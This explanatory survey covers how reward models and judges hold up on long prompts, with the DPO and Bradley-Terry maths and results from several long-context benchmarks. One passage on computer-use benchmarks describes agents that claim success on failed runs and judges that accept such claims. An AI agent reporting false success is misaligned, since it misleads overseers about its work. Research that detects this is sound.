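# Length generalisation of reward models in long-context preference learning

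## What is a reward model, and what does a longer prompt change?

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, or picks the best of several, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models because people cannot rate every answer a large language model produces during training. They usually make one by further training an existing language model on comparisons between answers to fairly short prompts. Length generalisation means staying accurate on contexts longer than those in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on prompts of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) generalises in length if it still picks the better answer when the prompt runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

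Long inputs have become a practical problem for reward models because language models now do longer tasks. A "deep research" task, in which a model searches and reads over many steps before it reports, can take more than 10,000 tokens, and Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *LongRM* that people cannot feasibly annotate such material at scale. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with agents, which are language models that call software tools. The judge has to assess a whole record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, over as many as 64 turns.

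### From preferences to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. A language model writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. The recipe assumes that some hidden reward r(x, y) lies behind the labels, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

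p(y_w preferred | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is called the margin, and it equals the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, given the same prompt. Labellers prefer y_w 50% of the time when the margin is 0, about 82% when it is 1.5, and about 38% when it is −0.5.

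Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers fit a model r_φ to the labels, where φ stands for its trainable parameters. They minimise the logistic ranking loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

L = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

A pair with margin 0 contributes 0.69 to the average loss, and a pair with margin 1.5 contributes 0.20. When the model scores the worse response far above the better one, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

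Only the margin enters this formula, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the scores therefore don't show which answer is better. This is harmless when every comparison stays within one prompt, but it needs more care when the two prompts are a short and a long version of the same task.

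The reward model then steers training. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes π_θ, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ(y|x) || π_ref(y|x))

The reference policy π_ref is normally the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and the coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The penalty is used partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. But the penalty compares distributions over answers to a given prompt, so it doesn't help when the prompt itself is unfamiliar, for instance because it is a hundred times longer than anything in the preference data. The policy is then trained on the reward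 model's mistakes. These mistakes also matter after training if a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Scores, written verdicts and implicit rewards

The model r_φ above is a discriminative reward model, which means it outputs a single number for each answer. To produce that number, developers typically add a linear layer on top of a language model's last layer. The model processes each answer separately, together with the prompt, and the answer with the higher number is taken as the preferred one.

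A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement of which answer is better, often with an explanation. It commonly reads both answers together. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryRewardBench*, focus on this kind because they consider it the only one that could assess the running notes a model keeps while working through a long text. Because these reward models write their judgements as text, a program sometimes cannot parse the verdict. The benchmark counts such outputs as errors, so a judge choosing between two answers can score below the 50% expected from random guessing. A generative reward model that only names a winner also gives no margin between the answers, so a theorem about ranking losses does not apply to it directly.

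An implicit reward needs no separate model at all. It is the score that a preference-optimised policy assigns to an answer through its own probabilities, and it comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They start from the penalised objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

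In words: take the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The ratio measures how much more likely the answer y is under the optimised policy than under the reference, given the prompt x. The same coefficient β as before converts the logarithm of this ratio into reward. With β = 0.1, if optimisation makes an answer twenty times more likely, the first term is about 0.3. The last term contains the partition function Z(x), which does the rescaling. It sums π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and estimating it takes a great deal of computation.

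DPO works because the normalising term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward margin between two answers to that prompt and never has to be estimated. This leaves a logistic ranking loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicitly, through the reference model in the ratio of policy to reference probabilities.

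The partition function Z(x) cancels only between answers to the same prompt. Adding forty pages to the prompt generally changes Z(x), so the first term alone does not give the change in an answer's reward. Related methods avoid the partition function by defining the reward differently. SimPO uses β times the answer's log-probability divided by its length, with no reference policy, and ORPO uses the answer's log-odds.

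### What "longer" can mean

To study length, one needs a short and a long prompt that pose the same task. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, a method for long-context preference training, supply a split that serves well here. A long context consists of text relevant to the task, c_rel, and irrelevant text, c_irr. With an instruction I, the two prompts are

x_long = [c_rel, c_irr; I] and x_short = [c_rel; I]

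The compression rate ρ is the share of the long context that is relevant. For question answering it is usually well below 100%, since a few passages in a long file settle the answer. For translation of a whole document it is exactly 100%, because every sentence is relevant, so x_short and x_long are the same prompt. In the training data that Sun and colleagues built from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the short contexts average 1,100 tokens and the long ones 7,500, a ratio of about 15%. The true share of relevant text may be lower, because the short contexts may also contain distractors. The recipe fills a context up to a target length with unrelated documents, and Sun and colleagues describe the long version as having more distractors than the short one.

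The term "compression rate" comes from research on summarisation, where it has a different meaning. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cross-lingual Summarization and Machine Translation with Compression Rate*, use it for the ratio of information in a summary to information in its source, which they approximate by the ratio of lengths. This is roughly the reciprocal of the measure used in data compression, so a high rate means little compression. Their ratio also compares an output with an input, while ρ compares two parts of an input. A summary may be 25% as long as its source, a typical figure in their data, but its writer may need nearly all of the source, which would put ρ close to 100%.

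A prompt can grow through irrelevant padding or through more relevant text, spread further apart. For example, whether a contract allows early termination may depend on a definition on page 2 and an amendment on page 60. The answers can also be long. The theory in *SoLoPO* covers padding. It relates the loss on x_long to the loss on x_short, so it is informative when the two prompts differ by text that a judge could safely skip. If the relevant text grows, x_short grows too, and a reward model that fails on sixty pages of relevant clauses will fail on both prompts. At ρ = 100% the prompts are identical, so comparing them gives no information. Sun and colleagues state that their framework addresses long inputs and does not directly deal with long generation.

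Agent records do not fit neatly into this scheme. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, both candidates share the same tool descriptions and user request, and the long part is the pair of trajectories being compared. By the definitions here, much of that length belongs to the answers. Wang and colleagues also object that earlier long-context studies of reward models often extend their contexts artificially and so miss the natural complexity of agent work. The objection is fair, but artificial padding has a large advantage because it holds the answers and the relevant text fixed, so any change in the judgement must come from the added material or from the shift in position it causes.

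A model may also be unable to make good use of a context that fits within its window, the maximum number of tokens it accepts. Developers can enlarge the window by rescaling the model's information about token positions or by further training, but this only guarantees that the model will accept the input. Sun and colleagues cite estimates that language models effectively use just 10–20% of their input capacity, or roughly 13,000 to 26,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window. Those estimates concern fairly old models that answer questions, so they are a loose guide to reward models. The evidence on judging is similar, however. All thirteen models in *MemoryRewardBench* have windows of at least 128,000 tokens, but their average accuracies range from 75% down to 38%, and the generative reward models in the *LongRM* experiments fell below 50% at only 4,000 tokens.

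### One question, two passages, then forty more

One question in the *SoLoPO* training data asks for the founding year of the institution that owned a newspaper called *The Collegian*. Suppose the short prompt contains two passages, one naming Houston Baptist University as the owner and the other giving 1960 as its founding year. The chosen answer identifies the owner, then its founding year, and ends with 1960. The rejected answer claims that the passages do not link the newspaper to an institution with a founding date, and ends with "No answer".

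A discriminative reward model might score these answers at 2.0 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented), which gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20 on the pair. If all passages are about 120 tokens long, adding forty on unrelated subjects lengthens the context from 240 tokens to 5,040, and ρ is then 2/42, or just under 5%. The right answer is still 1960, and the preference label doesn't change. If the model now scores the answers at 0.9 and 0.5, their order is still correct, but the margin shrinks to 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.51. If both scores had dropped by the same amount, the margin and the loss would have stayed the same.

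The reward model now has to locate two passages among forty-two and connect them before it can tell the answers apart. Style is little help, since the rejected answer is fluent and suitably cautious. What that answer lacks is called long context-response consistency by Tang and colleagues in *LongRM*, who attribute the failures they observed to reward models' focus on properties of the response alone, such as helpfulness and safety. The instruction in the *SoLoPO* data tells the answering model to end with "No answer" if the passages don't answer the question, so a reward model that has missed either of the two relevant passages will mistake the rejected answer for the correct one.

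## How accurately do existing reward models judge answers to long prompts?

Most open reward models from 2024 and 2025 judge answers to long prompts badly, and several stop giving usable verdicts. The loss of accuracy varies widely between models, though. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that GPT-5.6 was about as accurate at 64,000 tokens as at 4,000.

### How Long-RewardBench works

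Much of the evidence comes from Long-RewardBench, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues released with *LongRM* in October 2025. Its 1,900 items have contexts of up to 128K tokens and cover seven tasks: answering questions about long documents, summarisation, safety, learning from examples in the prompt, citation, code and mathematics. The items come from existing test sets for long-context language models, including LongBench, L-Eval, InfiniteBench and BABILong.

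Each source item has a question, a context and a reference answer. Tang and colleagues had various language models answer the question, then scored every answer with an automatic metric suited to the task. For summaries the metric is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one, so the labels come from metrics rather than people.

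In 1,000 of the items, the judge picks the better of two answers and explains its choice. In half of these pairs, the answers come from two different models. In the other half, one model wrote both answers, but Tang and colleagues degraded its input for one of them, for example by adding 4K to 8K tokens of distracting text or removing part of the context. The preferred answer typically scores 40–80% higher on the metric, so few pairs should be close. The remaining 900 items are "best-of-N" tasks, in which the judge ranks two, three or four answers. In sets of four, the best answer gets more than 90% of the reference score and the worst gets less than 15%.

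### The drop at 4K tokens

In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues tested four generative reward models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B are general language models, while Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B had further training as judges. All four judged pairs of answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 cases in each of seven length intervals.

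Most of the models did well under 1K tokens, and Skywork-Critic answered nearly 100% of the document questions correctly. At 4K tokens all four scored below 50%, and none stayed consistently above 50% at greater lengths. At 128K only Skywork-Critic exceeded 50%, and only slightly, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems. The 8B-parameter Qwen3 did nearly as well as the 70B-parameter models, so size alone didn't help much.

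The pairwise half of the full benchmark gives a less uniform picture. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of seven generative models before any of the training proposed in *LongRM*:

| Model | Trained as a judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
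| Selene-Mini-8B | yes | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | yes | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | no | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B scores 74.9% at 4K here, though it fell below 50% at that length in the preliminary study. Nine of the twelve unmodified generative models that Tang and colleagues tested also score above 50% at 4K. The collapse at 4K therefore applies to the two preliminary tasks, not to long prompts in general. But at 128K, only three of the twelve are still above 50%.

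Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B appear to improve with length, but this is probably because the benchmark's mix of tasks changes. Across both formats, summaries and safety make up 60% of the items at 4K. At 128K there are no safety items, and questions about documents make up 46%. The changing mix could also account for part of the falls in score. Padding the same prompts to different lengths would avoid this problem.

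The same models do better on RewardBench, a standard benchmark with short prompts, where they average between 71% and 89%. The tasks also differ, but the gap is large. On Long-RewardBench as a whole, Qwen2.5-72B reaches 42.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.9% and Llama-3.3-70B 37.8%, against 37.5% for random choice. The other nine generative models score below chance, and the lowest is Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B at 7.8%.

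These averages combine pairwise comparisons with the much harder task of ranking three or four answers. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gets about 56% of the pairs right but almost none of the rankings, which leaves it with 29.6% overall. The figure for random choice may also be too low. It is correct if a ranking counts only when the whole order is right, but Tang and colleagues define the score in their appendix as the share of positions that match. Under that definition, chance would be about 43.4%, above the score of every generative model in its original state.

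### Why "near-random" is the wrong description

Tang and colleagues call judgements on contexts beyond 4K tokens "near-random". A judge guessing at random on 150 pairs would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time, and some of the scores are in that range. But the chance of guessing all 150 wrong is about one in 10^45, so Llama-3.3-70B's score of 0% needs another explanation. It is hardly more plausible that the model read every pair and always chose the worse answer, because it would have to identify the better answer every time.

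Unusable output explains such scores much better. Suppose that a share u of a model's outputs contains no valid verdict and counts as wrong, and that the model is right in a share a of the remaining cases. Its score is then

s = (1 − u) · a

If the valid verdicts are at least as accurate as coin flips, a is at least 0.5, and the unusable share u must be at least 1 − 2s, where s is the score. Con-J-Qwen2-7B scores 0.8% at 128K, so at least 98% of its outputs must be unusable. Llama-3.3-70B scores 36.5% at the same length, so the minimum is 27%. If half of its outputs were unusable, it would be right in 73% of the rest, making it a decent judge that often formats its output incorrectly. The score alone can't distinguish this from a model that no longer uses the context. Tang and colleagues attribute the many averages below chance to "severe format misalignment", which fits poorly with their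 phrase about randomness.

For some models the cause may be simpler still. Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B score exactly 0% from 16K tokens on, and both descend from base models with windows of about 8K tokens. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) documents a milder effect in judges of code, which are less accurate when a prompt exceeds the window and loses part of its text, especially if the window is short. But the window can't explain everything. Con-J-Qwen2-7B accepts 32K tokens and is already down to 27.4% at 16K. (Extending its window to 128K raised its long-context scores somewhat and lowered its short-context ones.)

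Discriminative reward models always return a number, so they can't fail on format. Tang and colleagues tested two, GRM-Llama3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which average 47.6% and 50.1%. Both score higher than every generative model that had no LongRM training. On the pairwise items alone, weighted by the number of pairs in each task, the 8B Skywork model is right about 72% of the time, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-72B and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claims that "current reward models" fail at long contexts are based mostly on generative models, and a good part of that failure probably comes from not giving the verdict in the required format.

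### Where generative judges go wrong

Tang and colleagues inspected the written judgements and described two common faults. Sometimes the judge departs from the requested format or gives a verdict that ignores the context. At other times its verdict contradicts its explanation, such as when it explains why answer A is better and then picks B.

Tang and colleagues see the contradictions as a hopeful sign, since a model that explains the difference correctly must have the basic ability to judge. Their training method tries to make the verdict and explanation agree. Their reasoning seems right for those cases, but how far it generalises depends on how common they are. The classification also unhelpfully groups format errors with ignored context. A developer can easily fix a format error by asking the model again or restricting its output, but this won't correct a judge that hasn't used the context.

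In the appendix, Tang and colleagues analyse attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They use a synthetic task whose context includes supporting facts, which the model needs, and interfering facts, which could mislead it. They compute two scores. The first is the share of supporting or interfering tokens that are among those receiving the most attention from each attention head at each step of the output. For the second, they multiply the attention weights by the gradient of the prediction loss, which estimates how much each connection between tokens contributes to the output.

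The two scores disagree. Some tokens strongly affect the prediction by the gradient measure but receive little attention, while much of the attention goes to irrelevant text. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to attend to the critical parts of the context, and that this causes the wrong answers. The first conclusion is a reasonable reading of the scores, but the second would need an intervention, such as forcing more attention onto the supporting facts and checking whether verdicts improve. The pattern may also be a general weakness of language models with long inputs, with little connection to reward modelling.

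### How reliable are the labels?

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so a faithful summary in different words can score lower than a clumsier one that copies the reference's phrases. The wide gap in scores between the two answers reduces this risk. In half of the pairs, one answer was also written without the relevant pages, which usually makes it worse by any standard. But the labels still come from a metric rather than from human judgments, and a reward model trained on human preferences may disagree with them for good reasons.

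Some results on Long-RewardBench suggest that this happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 37.9% on the 140 safety pairs, roughly three standard errors below chance, but 89.6% on the safety part of RewardBench. Length is an unlikely cause, because nearly all the safety items in Long-RewardBench have short contexts by its standards. Format problems could be the cause, but they should be worst at 128K, where the same model judges 80.9% of pairs correctly.

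The ranking items look more suspicious. When a set contains two answers, ranking them is the same task as choosing the better one. Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 41.0% of the 300 two-answer ranking items right, compared with 59–83% on the pairwise tasks. Formatting errors cannot explain this result, and random guessing would very rarely score so low. Either the ranking labels conflict with the preferences the model has learned, or something went wrong in the scoring. The pairwise results are safer to use until human readers have checked a sample of the rankings.

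### Memory and agent records

Several later benchmarks lengthen something other than the prompt. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) has long answers, and the tests on agents have long records of actions. The closest successor is *MemoryRewardBench*, from the same group as *LongRM*. For each of its 2,400 pairs, the judge receives a context of 8K to 128K tokens and two sets of running notes that a model made while it worked through the text or conversation, or while it wrote a long answer in stages. Tang and colleagues deliberately produced most of the worse notes, for example by removing key information from the source or skipping updates.

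All the judges are generative. Claude Opus 4.5, the best on average, scores 70.9% at 8K, 79.7% at 16K and 68.8% at 128K. Gemini 3 Pro falls from 71.6% to 63.3% over the whole range. Several models in Tang and colleagues' results peak at 16K or 32K, and Qwen2.5-7B rises from 28.9% to 45.6%, although they write that performance "invariably declines" with length. Llama-3.3-70B declines most clearly, from 65.4% at 8K to 35.8% at 128K.

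That last figure is close to the model's 36.5% at 128K on Long-RewardBench. Llama-3.3-70B also does badly when it answers questions itself. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), its accuracy falls by 28.3 percentage points between 32K and 128K tokens, and two other large Llama models lose about as much. So its failure as a judge probably comes more from how Llama models handle long text than from anything specific to judging.

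The type of flaw in the notes affects accuracy at least as much as length does. When one set of notes lacks essential information, Claude Opus 4.5 picks the right set in more than 90% of cases. When one set contains redundant or irrelevant additions instead, it picks the right set in about half. The labels may partly explain the second result. The main text of *MemoryRewardBench* describes the notes with additions as the worse ones, but the appendix describes the reverse for some pairs, where the full record is preferred over a version that omits the faulty updates.

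Tang and colleagues also presented pairs in both orders. When only one set of notes led to a correct final answer, the judges mostly gave the same verdict in both orders. When both sets did and differed only in quality, the judges tended to favour whichever came first. Most of the open models in this test became markedly inconsistent beyond 32K tokens, which an accuracy figure from a single order would not show.

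Wang and colleagues assembled 1,171 pairs of tool-use records to test how well models judge agents. Panels of three language models scored the records, and two people checked 291 of the pairs, with substantial agreement between them. The test includes all three kinds of judge that developers use: discriminative reward models, language models trained as judges, and general language models. Qwen-Plus, a general model, has the best average, at 69.96%. The discriminative Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B gets 69.21% and GPT-5 gets 68.54%, while another discriminative model, with 27B parameters, gets 52.78%.

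Accuracy in this test is fairly stable below 4K tokens and drops sharply beyond 32K, where several judges fall below chance. The drop is steepest for judges that read both records at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because two records double the load. Consistent with this, the discriminative models, which read one record at a time, decline more smoothly. The results beyond 32K call for caution because few of the 1,171 pairs can reach that length. The longest single-record input has 29,622 tokens and category averages range from about 1,200 to 6,600, so an input can exceed 32K only when it joins two unusually long records.

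In two benchmarks on computer use, where an agent operates a screen, judges give a verdict on a single record instead of a preference. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 judge models on 1,019 human-labelled records of up to 100 steps. The judges typically err by accepting failed runs in which the agent claims success. They reject real successes far less often. A reward model with this fault would teach an agent to claim success even when it has failed. *AgentHorizon* (2026) has 1,373 pairs of instructions and records, with up to 300 screenshots per record. It compares eleven judges, which either receive the whole record at once or search it with tools as coding agents. Searching helps some models but makes the open-weight ones worse. According to the paper, the difficulty is finding and checking the often hidden evidence that the task was completed properly.

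### Newer models on Long-RewardBench

Subramanian's test is the most direct update because it uses 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with contexts from 4K to 64K tokens. It compares GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with 14 "decision models", which read a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option without generating text. Subramanian gave each judge every pair in both orders. The generative judges had to output only a verdict and a probability, which leaves less room for formatting errors than a written explanation does.

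GPT-5.6 chose the preferred answer in about 81% of cases at every length. The best decision models scored 10 to 12 points lower. Two of them rejected some of the long inputs, which Subramanian counted as errors. With 243 pairs, each length interval holds only a few dozen, so a loss of several points at 64K could go unnoticed, though a collapse like Llama-3.3-70B's could not. GPT-5.6 already gets about 19% of pairs wrong at 4K, which suggests that its errors stem from hard pairs or doubtful labels and not from length.

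Other recent models still lose accuracy as the input grows, at least on related tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results on questions about long texts, not preference pairs, for Jev, one of the decision models in Subramanian's comparison, and the generative models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Jev's accuracy falls from 93.5% on contexts of 4K to 8K tokens to 74.5% at around 20K. All three models do worst when the decisive sentence is near the middle of the context. A judge with the same weakness would be less accurate on long prompts whose relevant passage is near the middle, and benchmarks that report accuracy only by total length would not show this.

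Subramanian's test includes no items at 128K tokens, where the older models did worst. It also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so the newest frontier models remain untested on Long-RewardBench.

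## Does training on short preference pairs carry over to long prompts?

Training on short preference pairs partly carries over to long prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained a policy on preference pairs with contexts of about 1,100 tokens, it improved almost as much at 8K tokens as a policy trained on longer contexts, but only a third as much at 16K. They scored the policy's answers, though, and there is much less evidence on reward models.

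Short preference pairs may be enough if a model learns to read long text before it learns to judge answers. On this view, it learns to find information in long documents during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. Preference training then only has to teach it which answers are better, and short pairs can do this because a fault such as an invented date is a fault at any prompt length.

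Sceptics reply that a reward model can do well on short prompts by relying on cues in the answer itself, such as fluency or a confident tone. If these cues usually correlate with quality, the training data does little to teach the model to check an answer against a distant passage. The model would then rely on the same cues at 32K tokens, where they are no longer enough.

### Training on 1,100 and on 7,500 tokens

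Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it 5,000 preference pairs, with contexts averaging either 1,100 or 7,500 tokens. They did this with DPO, SimPO and ORPO, and also ran plain SFT on the chosen answers. These are the resulting scores on questions in the style of RULER, a synthetic benchmark that pads contexts to a set length:

| Training | Context in training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Average |
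|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 53.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 44.0 |
| SFT | 1,100 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 48.7 |
| SFT | 7,500 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| DPO | 1,100 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 56.6 |
| DPO | 7,500 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 62.2 |
| SimPO | 1,100 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 56.0 |
| SimPO | 7,500 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
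| ORPO | 1,100 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| ORPO | 7,500 | 64.9 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 55.1 |

Short-only DPO and long DPO tie at 4K, which is already well beyond the shorter training contexts. They are 15 points apart at 16K but only about 6 points apart at 32K, which is odd if length alone drives the gap. On average, short-only DPO achieves about 70% of the improvement that long DPO does.

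The advantage of long pairs nearly disappears with SimPO, and with ORPO the short pairs do slightly better at every length. A difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but it is hard to claim from these results that long preference pairs are generally better. The SFT results give more support to doubts that short-context training carries over to long prompts. After SFT on short contexts, the model does worse at 32K than before any of this training.

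Sun and colleagues built their training contexts by the same method as RULER's, which makes RULER a favourable test for carry-over. LongBenchV2, a set of multiple-choice questions on varied real documents, is a less favourable test. The starting model scores 29.3 on LongBenchV2, and short-only training lowers this to 25.5 with DPO and 24.6 with SimPO. Each question has four options, so both trained models score about the 25% expected from guessing.

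Long training doesn't reliably prevent this apparent loss from short training. Long DPO scores 29.7, but long SimPO scores 25.4 and long ORPO scores 26.6, both below short-only ORPO at 29.3. The biggest fall under short-only DPO, from 36.9 to 29.7, is on contexts under 32K tokens. Beyond 32K, the starting model was already close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall. All of the training questions came from MuSiQue, and this lack of variety may have lowered scores as much as the short contexts did.

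### Good answers and good judgement can come apart

All these scores measure the policy's answers. Although the same probabilities produce both the answers and the implicit reward, the scores are not reliable evidence about the reward, because a policy can rank answers well and still be unable to write a good one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can learn to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without being able to generate correct answers. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. They trained a small language model on pairs of a valid and an invalid route. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a valid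 route.

They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can put every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. A policy that started with one chance in a billion could then rank every pair correctly and still have only about one chance in 6.7 million of writing a correct answer.

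The inference also fails in the other direction, because a policy identical to its reference gives every answer an implicit reward of zero, however good its own answers are. After short-only DPO, the implicit reward at 16K could therefore be better or worse than the score of 45.3 suggests. One could test this by computing implicit rewards for the same pairs of answers with the context padded to 4K, 16K and 32K tokens, and counting how often the chosen answer still has the higher reward.

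### Reward models and longer answers

*Long-form RewardBench* includes an experiment that trains reward models on data of different lengths, but it varies the length of the answer instead of the prompt. The researchers built 30,000 preference pairs, split them into four groups by answer length, and trained discriminative and generative reward models on each group. They tested every model on the benchmark, where answers average about 3,000 tokens.

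The discriminative models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer answers, and their accuracy also depended heavily on the base model, with Qwen well ahead of Llama. The discriminative models coped with sequences longer than those in their training data, which supports the view that, for these models, training on short examples carries over to longer ones. This is also consistent with their better results on Long-RewardBench.

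However, a long answer gives the judge more text to assess, while a long prompt gives it more text to search before it can assess anything, and most of that text may be irrelevant. A discriminative model could assess long answers well and still miss two relevant passages among forty-two in a long prompt.

A further test in *Long-form RewardBench* gives a reason to worry about whether training on short pairs carries over to longer text. The test used answers of 1K to 8K tokens written by Gemini 2.5. One copy of each answer had false or harmful statements inserted, and the other had harmless counterparts in the same places. GPT-4o, a generative judge, became less accurate as answers got longer, and did worst when the error was in the middle. An 8B-parameter discriminative model from Skywork was fairly robust to length, but it caught errors near the end of the answer more often than earlier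 ones.

The researchers suggest that this comes from the training data. Both sequences in a pair begin with the same prompt, so the model may learn to focus on the later part of its input. If they are right, training on preference pairs could teach a reward model to neglect the prompt. This would rarely matter with a short prompt, but in a long-context task the prompt contains the evidence.

### Are implicit rewards worse at generalising?

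Discriminative reward models seem to generalise better than the implicit reward learned through DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three language models with 2B to 7B parameters. On test pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the discriminative model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

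In one of those settings, Lin and colleagues changed the type of prompt, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The discriminative model again did better. This is only weak evidence about length, because news articles tend to be longer than Reddit posts but also differ in subject and style, and neither comes close to tens of thousands of tokens.

In later work, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, using six language models with up to 8B parameters. On held-out chat pairs, the discriminative models averaged 75.2% and the implicit rewards 64.6%. When a language model paraphrased or translated the answers, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code the order reversed, with 62.1% for the discriminative models and 72.0% for the implicit rewards. Implicit rewards therefore generalise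 worse when familiar content is reworded, but can generalise better when the subject changes.

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer. Their analysis of discriminative models also shows what carry-over to a long prompt would require. Let h(x, y) be the vector that the language model computes for a prompt and answer, which the final linear layer turns into a reward. They assume that training changes only this last layer. A step on the pair (y_w, y_l) with prompt x then changes the reward of an answer y' to a prompt x' by

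η · g · ⟨h(x', y'), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly similar directions. Now take x = x_short and x' = x_long, and apply the formula to both answers. Subtracting gives the change in the margin on the long prompt:

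η · g · ⟨h(x_long, y_w) − h(x_long, y_l), h(x_short, y_w) − h(x_short, y_l)⟩

Training on the short pair thus widens the long-context margin if the model represents the difference between the two answers in much the same way after both prompts. In the example of *The Collegian*, the difference represented after the short prompt might include the fact that the passages support one of the answers. If the model fails to pick out the relevant passages among forty others, only differences in style remain. The inner product then shrinks, and training on the short pair barely widens the long-context margin. If the difference changes direction so much that the inner product becomes negative, training on the short pair narrows that margin.

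This puts the disagreement between the hopeful and sceptical views in measurable terms, because the inner product takes little compute. It is also consistent with one part of the hopeful view, namely that much depends on how well the underlying language model reads long text before preference training starts. Assuming a fixed language model is a serious simplification, since developers usually train all the parameters. Razin and colleagues did so in their experiments, and the results still matched their predictions about wording.

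For implicit rewards, the corresponding formula also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase of it. In a simple experiment with hand-written statements of agreement and disagreement, the implicit rewards ranked the original answers perfectly but got about 98% of the paraphrased pairs wrong.

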